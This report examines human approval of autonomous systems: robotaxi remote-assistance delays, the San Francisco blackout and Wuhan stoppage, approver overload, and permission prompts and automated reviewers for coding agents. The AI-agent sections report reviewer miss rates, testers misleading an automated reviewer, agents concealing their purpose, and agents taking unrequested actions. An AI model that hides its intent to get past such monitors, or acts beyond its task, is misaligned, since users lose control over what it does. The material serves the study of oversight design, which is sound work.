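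A fast network also can't remove the delay within the vehicle. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested a remotely driven vehicle on a mobile network. The lag between a steering command and the vehicle's response was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds, and the steering mechanism contributed to it. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle travels about four metres in 750 milliseconds.

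### The four parts of an approval delay

An approver's answer takes longer to arrive than a steering command because the approver has to consider the request. The total delay is the time the request takes to cross the link, plus the wait for a free approver, the time that person takes to decide, and the time the answer takes to travel back.

Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when it asks for help. The link takes 250 milliseconds each way, an assistant is available immediately, and the decision takes five seconds.

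| Part of the delay | Time | Distance the car travels |
|---|---|---|
| Link, car to person | 0.25 s | 2.5 m |
| Waiting for a free person | 0 s | 0 m |
| Human decision | 5 s | 50 m |
| Link, person to car | 0.25 s | 2.5 m |
| Total | 5.5 s | 55 m |

The link accounts for 5 of the 55 metres. If the company moved its staff closer and cut the latency to 150 milliseconds each way, the link's share would fall to 3 metres and the total to 53. An assistant who decided one second sooner would shorten the total by 10 metres. If all the assistants were busy, the queue could add more distance than the link and the decision together.

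The car must wait for the total delay, but the assistant's decision may be based on a more recent view of the scene. If the assistant watches live video until they press the button, the last picture they see is about a quarter of a second old, and their answer takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. Including reaction time, the view is roughly a second old when the approval reaches the car. If the assistant decides from a still image sent with the request, the view is 5.5 seconds old, and a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers more than 27 metres in that time. Live video therefore makes stale approvals less likely, even if the decision takes just as long.

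### What the robotaxi companies disclosed

In February 2026, Markey's office wrote to seven US companies asking for the average and worst-case times between a vehicle's request and a person starting to deal with it, and between the person's response and the vehicle acting on it. Together, these intervals include the wait for an available person as well as the communication delay.

The companies that gave delay figures mostly gave them for the link alone. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports the results, drawing on the companies' replies and later correspondence. The round-trip times below are sums or doublings of the one-way figures.

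| Company | Typical one-way latency | Approximate round trip | Worst case reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 300 ms | None |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 500 ms | None |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | None |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | 380 ms | None |
| Zoox | None | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None | – | None |
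| Tesla | None | – | None |

Doubling a one-way latency can give the wrong round-trip time. Motional's link, for example, is almost four times slower towards the person than back, presumably because video travels that way and only a short message returns. The worst cases deserve more attention than the averages. If May Mobility's worst case of 500 milliseconds is a one-way figure, as its average is, a round trip with that delay each way takes one second.

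Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, gave no latency figure and argued that the truck's safety does not depend on latency. Aurora's remote staff only advise, and if nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's reply did not address the latency question, and the company withheld some answers as trade secrets.

Waymo came closest to describing the whole delay. In its letter, Waymo said the average time from a car's request to its receipt of an answer is "a matter of seconds", including both transmission over the link and the person's work. It gave no exact number or worst case. It also said the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. The average therefore reveals little about the cases where the car holds still until a person responds.

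None of the seven letters gives the total delay, although at least one company measures it. Motional evaluates its remote staff partly on how long they take to connect to a request and resolve it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. Its report still compares the companies' latencies with the 300-millisecond figure from the simulator study. It says this latency can make remote driving "dangerous", which is a stronger description than the February letters gave. But the study was about remote driving, which nearly all the companies deny their staff do. A 300-millisecond limit on the link would also leave out the seconds a person spends deciding. A useful standard for remote assistance would have to cover the time from request to action and specify what the vehicle must do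 if the answer is late.

Tesla is the main exception on remote driving. As a last resort, its staff can take direct control of a stationary or nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that would let US staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but it had never used the tool outside training. The low speeds make sense given the experiments, because during a half-second round trip a car travels a little over two metres at 10 mph and less than half a metre at 2 mph.

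### Stopping first or approving with conditions

Ordinary approval is risky for a moving car because, by the time it arrives, the car has moved on from the scene the remote assistant was looking at. The simplest solution is for the car to stop before asking. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in about 17 metres, compared with the 55 metres it would otherwise cover while waiting. Motional describes this sequence for unusual traffic controls at pick-up and drop-off points. The car stops, sends the remote agent a proposed plan, and waits for the agent to approve it or suggest another.

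A car can also request approval while it is still moving, if it does so early enough. Suppose it detects a blocked lane 80 metres ahead and must start braking 17 metres from it. The car can travel 63 metres before braking, which takes 6.3 seconds. An answer that takes 5.5 seconds arrives in time, but if it takes 7 seconds, the car must already be slowing down when it arrives. The deadline depends on speed and distance, so no fixed time limit suits every request.

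In either case, the permission should be conditional. The remote worker should authorize the car to go only if the path is still clear when it starts, and the car should check this. The companies say they already work this way. May Mobility wrote in its letter that the vehicle must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it, and that the system blocks expired commands. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the route. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the remote worker had seen old images.

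That deals with delay well when the car can recognize what has changed. A car that sees the cyclist doesn't need the assistant to have seen them too. But cars ask for help partly because they are unsure how to interpret a scene, and then their own check may be least reliable on the point in doubt. Suppose a police officer is directing traffic, and the car asks whether a gesture means "come forward". If the officer signals "stop" while the answer is on its way, a car that couldn't interpret the first gesture may not understand the second. Markey's office also doubts the companies' assurances, because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

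For this reason, the conditions should be facts the machine can observe reliably, such as an empty lane or an unpaid invoice. If an approval depends on something only the person can judge, the machine should stay stopped and the person should keep watching until it moves. Even then, the round-trip delay limits what the person can see in time.

### Approving a whole plan

Requiring human approval for every step would be impractical for a Mars rover. A radio signal from Earth takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. If a rover needed approval for each metre of a 100-metre drive, and each round trip took 40 minutes, the waits alone would last almost three days. Rover teams instead approve a plan in advance, typically for a Martian day or more, and send it as a batch of commands. Onboard software then checks for hazards and faults, and stops the rover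 if something falls outside the team's limits.

Robotaxi staff also approve short multi-step plans. Motional gives the example of two successive lane changes to get around a blocked area. If the car needed separate approval for each change, it might have to wait in the middle lane for the second answer.

Approving a plan replaces many waits with one and lets the approver see how the steps fit together. A manager who approves ten $5,000 payments one at a time may not notice that together they will empty the account, but would probably notice if they were on a single list. With more time to review, the approver can also test the plan first. Sheridan proposed a simulator in which operators would try commands on a computer model and send them to the real machine only when satisfied.

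Someone who approves a whole plan decides the later steps with older information than someone who approves each action separately. They have to anticipate what the first step might reveal instead of learning from it before allowing the second. A mistake in the plan can also affect every step that relies on it. The approver may also change their mind too late, since an order to stop a Mars rover takes as long to arrive as any other signal.

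| | Approving each action | Approving a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | One wait per action | One wait, if nothing unexpected happens |
| Information | Can include the results of earlier steps | Dates from before the first step |
| Interactions between steps | Easy to miss | Visible together |
| A mistaken approval | Usually affects one action | Can affect many |
| Work left to the machine | Recheck one action before it starts | Recheck each step and recognize when the plan no longer fits |

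The approval for each step of a plan has to be as specific as the approval for a single action, for example "Pay these ten invoices, to these accounts, if the balance stays above $20,000". The gate must check the balance before every payment, because the fifth payment may break a condition that held for the first four.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. The approver permits a series of steps and marks where the agent must stop and ask again, such as before an irreversible action or a choice that depends on an earlier result. The manager might approve nine payments to regular suppliers together but require a new request for the tenth because that supplier's bank account has just changed.

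## Can the approver keep up when many machines ask at once?

An approver who needs five seconds to decide can still take minutes to answer if other requests are ahead in the queue. A small staff can normally handle a large fleet because its requests arrive at scattered times. But a power cut or a storm can make hundreds of machines request approval at once, as happened to Waymo during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025.

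### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo later told the state utilities commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM.

The first few hours went fairly smoothly, and the cars only sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing at dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first public account, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply and added to the congestion.

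At 5:46 PM, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM, nearly an hour after the surge began, and worked faster to park cars or recall them to depots. It had begun recalling cars at about 3 PM because of power cuts at its own facilities.

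Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops were caused not by dark signals but by heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour or ordinary delays such as a congested merge. The count therefore doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer, and the 96% figure doesn't show how long cars blocked the road.

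City officials described more serious effects. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. It also referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops rather than cars. Waymo had told the commission in January about a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

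The city also had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and at least one caller waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in assistance requests had slowed its responses to both the hotline and the cars.

Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. The cars were following a rule that Waymo had adopted as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars to answer. Waymo says the rule had worked in smaller outages.

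The order in which staff answered may have mattered too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a jam is waiting for permission, answering the car behind it first gets neither moving. Smith was speculating about the cause, but had seen inadequate systems for managing excess requests elsewhere in the industry, and warned that a poor one could make delays spiral.

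### A queue with a fixed number of cars

A simple model shows how quickly such a queue can grow. The numbers are illustrative, not a reconstruction of what happened in San Francisco. Suppose each of 829 cars drives for 200 seconds, sends a request, waits until an approver has spent 20 seconds on it, and then repeats the cycle.

Let *N* be the number of cars, *c* the number of approvers, *s* the time an approver spends on a request, and *Z* the driving time between requests. If all the approvers are busy, together they finish *c*/*s* requests per second. Each car therefore gets one answer every *N*/(*c*/*s*) seconds. That interval consists of driving, waiting for a free approver and getting an answer, so the wait is:

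wait = *N*/(*c*/*s*) − *Z* − *s*

With 70 approvers, the staff finish 3.5 requests per second, and each car gets an answer about every 237 seconds. Driving takes 200 of those seconds and handling takes 20, which leaves a wait of about 17 seconds. With 35 approvers, the interval doubles to 474 seconds, but the driving and handling times stay the same, so the wait rises to about 254 seconds.

| Approvers | Driving between requests | Handling time | Wait for a free approver | Cars standing still |
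|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 200 s | 20 s | 17 s | 129 |
| 35 | 200 s | 20 s | 254 s | 479 |
| 35 | 400 s | 20 s | 54 s | 129 |
| 35 | 200 s | 10 s | 27 s | 129 |

Halving the staff makes the wait about 15 times as long and leaves more than half the cars standing still. But a company can shorten the wait without hiring anyone. If the cars drive twice as far between requests, the wait with 35 approvers falls from 254 seconds to 54. Halving the handling time instead cuts the wait to 27 seconds, provided the approvers can decide that fast without making more mistakes.

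The formula applies only when all the approvers are busy. Seventy-six or more approvers could keep up with evenly spaced requests, but requests sometimes bunch together, so some cars would still wait.

A waiting car doesn't send new requests, so the queue in this model can't grow forever. On a real street, the queue could get worse than the model predicts because stopped cars block other cars, and an answer may arrive so late that the scene has changed and the car has to ask again.

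### Why average demand misleads

Suppose that on an ordinary day each of the 829 cars asks for help once an hour. If each request takes 20 seconds, fewer than five approvers would be busy on average. If a blackout then makes every car ask after each 200 seconds of driving, the company would need 76 approvers. It would have a queue even if it had ten times as many as the ordinary day's average.

Staffing for the average load plus some margin works when requests are independent. One car meets roadworks while another meets a badly parked lorry, and across a large fleet the busy and quiet moments mostly cancel out. But a blackout gives every car in an area the same problem at once. Pooling more cars doesn't help then, because the larger fleet also sends more requests.

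*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), published before the blackout, gives a much larger example. It cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. It then considers an emergency in which 147,000 vehicles need help at once. Even if every operator were on duty, each would have nearly eight vehicles to deal with. Daw, Hampshire and Pender had already studied how to staff a remote support centre for driverless cars when requests arrive in batches, in *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2019).

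Waymo's public staffing figures date from February 2026, after the December blackout. At that time, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The 70 agents cover all of Waymo's cities. About half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

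A ratio of 43 to 1 could mean ample staff or far too few, depending on how often the cars ask for help. All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in 2026 refused to disclose how often this happens, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge the staff could handle. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives also declined to give the company's ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would have more capacity.

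### More staff or fewer requests

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal that the federal government should make companies provide backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). This would be expensive because most of the extra staff would be idle on an ordinary day. A company could instead train employees from other departments to help during a surge, though they would get little practice.

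Each operator might also handle several cars at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles past roadworks, found this feasible within limits, and participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one. But the participants were alert and rested, and operators three hours into a blackout might not do as well.

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It told the commission that it had added alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that it could react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo director told the hearing that cars notified of a blackout don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals at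 all.

One person's decision about the blackout replaces hundreds of decisions about individual junctions. This eliminates the queue but removes the human check on each crossing. Waymo had asked for that check because its cars were sometimes uncertain, and a message about the power supply doesn't show whether a particular junction is clear. The change is reasonable if the cars usually needed only to know why the lights were off. Waymo says its cars can confidently recognize inactive signals in most contexts.

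The company also has to foresee the kind of event, because an alert that counts dark-signal requests would not detect a flood. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The report doesn't attribute those jams to slow remote assistance.

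### When the approver saves time by checking less

Software agents can produce the same overload without any disaster. Suppose a manager supervises 30 agents that handle invoices, and each agent works for ten minutes between requests. If the manager spends 30 seconds on each request, the same formula gives a wait of four and a half minutes for the manager to become free. If the manager spends 20 seconds instead, the queue disappears.

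The manager can save those ten seconds by approving the payment without opening the invoice. To the company, all then seems well, because the agents get prompt answers and the log shows that a person approved every payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly goes wrong.

Most of the data comes from coding agents, because they often ask permission to run commands on a developer's computer. In early 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%.

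A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve 97% of them. To find out whether people are checking, researchers have to know which requests were bad.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

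That is strong evidence of poor checking in the test, but the figures may not apply to ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated replacement for the prompts.

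Independent evidence supports this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than among the others. Reviewing code does not replace reviewing actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

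Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The results are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

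*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

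The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code was sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality and couldn't rule this out. They did find that the submissions stayed about the same size and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The drop in comments is consistent with habituation, but also with better code, which gives reviewers less to comment on.

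Even a reviewer who wants to check may not get enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt might name the script the agent wants to run but not show what the script would do.

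### Ways to ask less often

The main argument for fewer prompts is that people's attention is limited and most prompts waste it. In a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 ran in a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer where an agent can do little damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. If the reviewer was right each time, a person answering all 720 prompts would have had to find about one bad request in every hundred.

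Frequent prompts also drive people to turn off the protection. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

Companies use several methods to reduce the number of prompts:

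- **Batching.** The user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may be reading the plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have found a danger.
- **Session-wide permission.** One approval covers similar actions until the session ends. This saves the most effort, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such permissions quietly widen what the agent can do.
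- **Risk tiers.** Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit them within the project without review, and checks actions that could do more damage, such as shell commands. How to draw these lines is a separate problem.
- **Automated first review.** Another AI model examines each risky action and approves it, blocks it or refers it to a person. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven denials and asked the user after the other three. That left 3 interruptions instead of 720.

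People may check more carefully when they get fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three arrangements with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had requested. One group was asked to decide on every action. In the second group, an AI model let 8 harmless actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

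| | Approve every action | Automated first review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who still blocked slightly fewer of them than people who were asked about every action. Fewer prompts saved time, but there was no sign that they made people more careful. However, a session of 18 actions may be too short to cause much fatigue, so the benefit could be larger over a working day.

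The standing rules did worst, mainly because people mostly avoided using them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Yan couldn't establish why this group approved more, and nobody's money or data was at risk.

In simulations that assumed people tire with each prompt, *Approve What, Exactly? (2026)* found that asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. If a manager has 50 invoices to approve, removing 45 that look routine helps only if the suspicious invoice is among the 5 left.

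### Where the errors go

When Anthropic gave its automated reviewer the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen, it blocked 89% of them, and its performance didn't fall in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused.

The reviewer did less well on mistakes that agents had made in real work. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had done, or tried to do, more than the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the missed cases, it recognized that the action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far.

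Critics can therefore object that automated review replaces human errors with errors by the reviewer, which are harder to notice. A person who reviews every command at least sees the dangerous ones on a screen, but nobody sees a prompt when the automated reviewer wrongly approves a command, and the user may not learn of the action until after the damage. Every customer is also exposed to the same weakness in the reviewer, whereas people tend to make different mistakes.

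The designer can make the reviewer stricter, but that brings back the interruptions. Anthropic's reviewer uses a fast filter to block anything suspicious, then a slower check to release the false alarms. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real mistakes and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. With the second check, the system blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of the mistakes.

Whether automated review is an improvement depends on how well people were checking before. If it catches 83% of real mistakes, it is better than a tired user who catches 14% but worse than a careful one who catches 95%, though these comparisons are rough because the tests used different cases. Anthropic calls switching to automated review "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

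Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This supports the automated system, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

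OpenAI's researchers also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. The reviewer never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent that hid its purpose could submit a request that looked harmless. Trębacz and colleagues therefore say the reviewer should not be treated as a guarantee of security.

### Checking the approvers

A company that keeps human approval needs to know whether its approvers still read the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The invoice company could occasionally send the manager a fake request with the wrong bank account and set the gate to block the payment whatever the manager answers. If the manager approves it, the company has direct evidence of poor checking before a thief can exploit it.

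Managers also need time to check requests. If the company rewards them for clearing requests quickly, testing them with planted errors will expose hasty approvals but not prevent them. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect part of any long run of approvals. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that approvers do better when they have something concrete to examine.

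Test results like these could also limit what a company may claim about its oversight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks state exactly how much each agent may do without a person, in a form that others can test. Under the draft, a bank that claims a person approves every material action would fail the test if its logs showed that approvers accepted requests reflexively.

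## Is stopping safe when the connection fails?

A machine that cannot get permission to act can usually stop. Stopping prevents unapproved actions, but it can be unsafe because it leaves the machine wherever it was when the connection failed, such as in a fast lane or partway through a bank transfer. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, in central China, creating a hazard.

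### The Wuhan stoppage

The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM that cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Tech Brew reports that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the count may cover only about a tenth of the fleet. The count doesn't show whether the other cars were parked, kept driving or stopped without being reported.

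Some robotaxis stopped in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step into traffic and called the police instead.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes passenger Lu Guanggu's account of the evening. Lu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue".

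Another passenger used the emergency button to reach a member of staff within about 15 seconds and left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that a different passenger pressed the button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone picked up. So at least some voice calls got through while the cars were stopped.

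### What made the cars stop

The police said only that they suspected a "system failure" and were still investigating. That description could cover a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the network between them.

Press accounts are more specific. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the stoppage, states that the cars stopped where they were because losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform triggered their "minimal risk strategy", the automatic response meant to bring a car to a minimal risk condition. The article doesn't identify a source for this.

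The in-car message about a network issue fits that account. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together suggested a communication breakdown rather than a failure of the driving software. But a faulty command from the servers could also have stopped them all. A lost connection is the most likely explanation based on the public evidence, though nobody has confirmed it.

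Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. FintecDaily reported that, by early September, Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed. Without that information, other companies can't tell whether the cars were designed to stop in traffic or stopped there because an attempt to pull over failed.

According to Lu, the car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded, which suggests that it had been able to drive all along and was waiting for contact with Apollo Go. But this is one passenger's account, and the car might have regained its connection at that moment for another reason.

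If the press accounts are right, the Wuhan cars seem to have needed a working connection simply to keep driving, so any interruption could make them stop. That is a much broader requirement than asking permission for a few difficult actions. In San Francisco's blackout, by contrast, Waymo's cars had asked about specific junctions and the staff were slow to reply.

### Stopping in the wrong place

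A stationary car on a fast road is hard for other drivers to avoid. Suppose a driver is approaching at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The approaching car travels 30 metres before the brakes come on and another 33 before it stops. If the driver recognizes the obstacle less than 63 metres away, braking alone won't prevent a collision. At night, behind a lorry or around a bend, the driver may not have that much warning.

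A driverless car that has lost its connection can do several things besides stopping in its lane:

| Fallback | What must still work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Other vehicles hit the car or get stuck behind it |
| Pull over | Sensors, steering and driving software, with free space at the roadside | The car has to change lanes without remote help |
| Drive to the next exit or car park | The same equipment for longer, with a map stored on board | A fault may turn out to be worse than it first appeared |

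The best choice depends on what has failed. If the car has lost its main sensors, stopping in the lane may be the least dangerous option, because changing lanes without them would be worse. But if only the link has failed, the car's sensors and steering still work, so it should be able to pull over or, on an elevated road with no shoulder, continue to an exit. Designers therefore need separate responses for a failed sensor and a lost link.

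Zhu said the cars should ideally have moved to the roadside. Tech Brew notes that companies generally design robotaxis to do this when something goes wrong, and that it wasn't clear why these cars did not.

Stopping can be acceptable for one car but not for 100. A single robotaxi stopped in a lane is an inconvenience, like any broken-down car, and one recovery crew can remove it. A hundred robotaxis stopped at once block several main roads, and the recovery crews have to drive through the resulting traffic. Safety tests of one car at a time will miss this problem. If all the cars depend on the same cloud service, its failure is a common-cause failure, so designers have to judge the fallback by what happens when the whole fleet uses it at once.

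### The permit freeze and the restart

A few weeks after the stoppage, the Chinese government suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The suspension limited how many cars a future failure could affect, but it didn't change how the cars already on the road would respond to one. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorities were allowing permits again by 23 July.

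Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. In early August, users reported that they could call cars again in three outlying districts, though in one of these some people ordered cars that never came. Service had still not fully returned in November. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that local authorities said Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

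### What Chinese and Californian rules require

China issued its first mandatory national safety standard for highly automated vehicles, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (唐 and 周, 2026) reports that it covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 and is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. At Level 3, a person in the car must take over when asked. At Level 4, the system must cope without one, as a robotaxi does.

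The draft completed in June required a vehicle with an unstable connection or no remote assistance to respond sensibly using its own systems rather than leave the problem to remote staff, according to ifeng. The final text is now public and includes requirements for remote assistance, TechNode reports, but the wording may have changed from the draft.

In an interview with 唐 (2026), published in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, said that a Level 3 vehicle should come to rest at the side of the road without obstructing traffic. Sun said a Level 4 vehicle should meet a higher requirement and reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. A robotaxi that stopped in the fast lane of a ring road would not meet that requirement. Inspectors could test for this by cutting a car's connection where it is hard to stop safely, such as on an elevated road with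 no shoulder.

Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October, require the operator to send staff to an immobilized driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. The measures also require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with special approval. The dispatch rule is useful because it doesn't depend on the link to the car, but an operator with 100 stopped cars would need many people on standby to meet it.

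California approved new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The text that the department published for comment in January, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), changes the definition of a minimal risk condition to require a stable stop. The old definition was a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle enters automatically when its driving system fails or a human driver doesn't take over.

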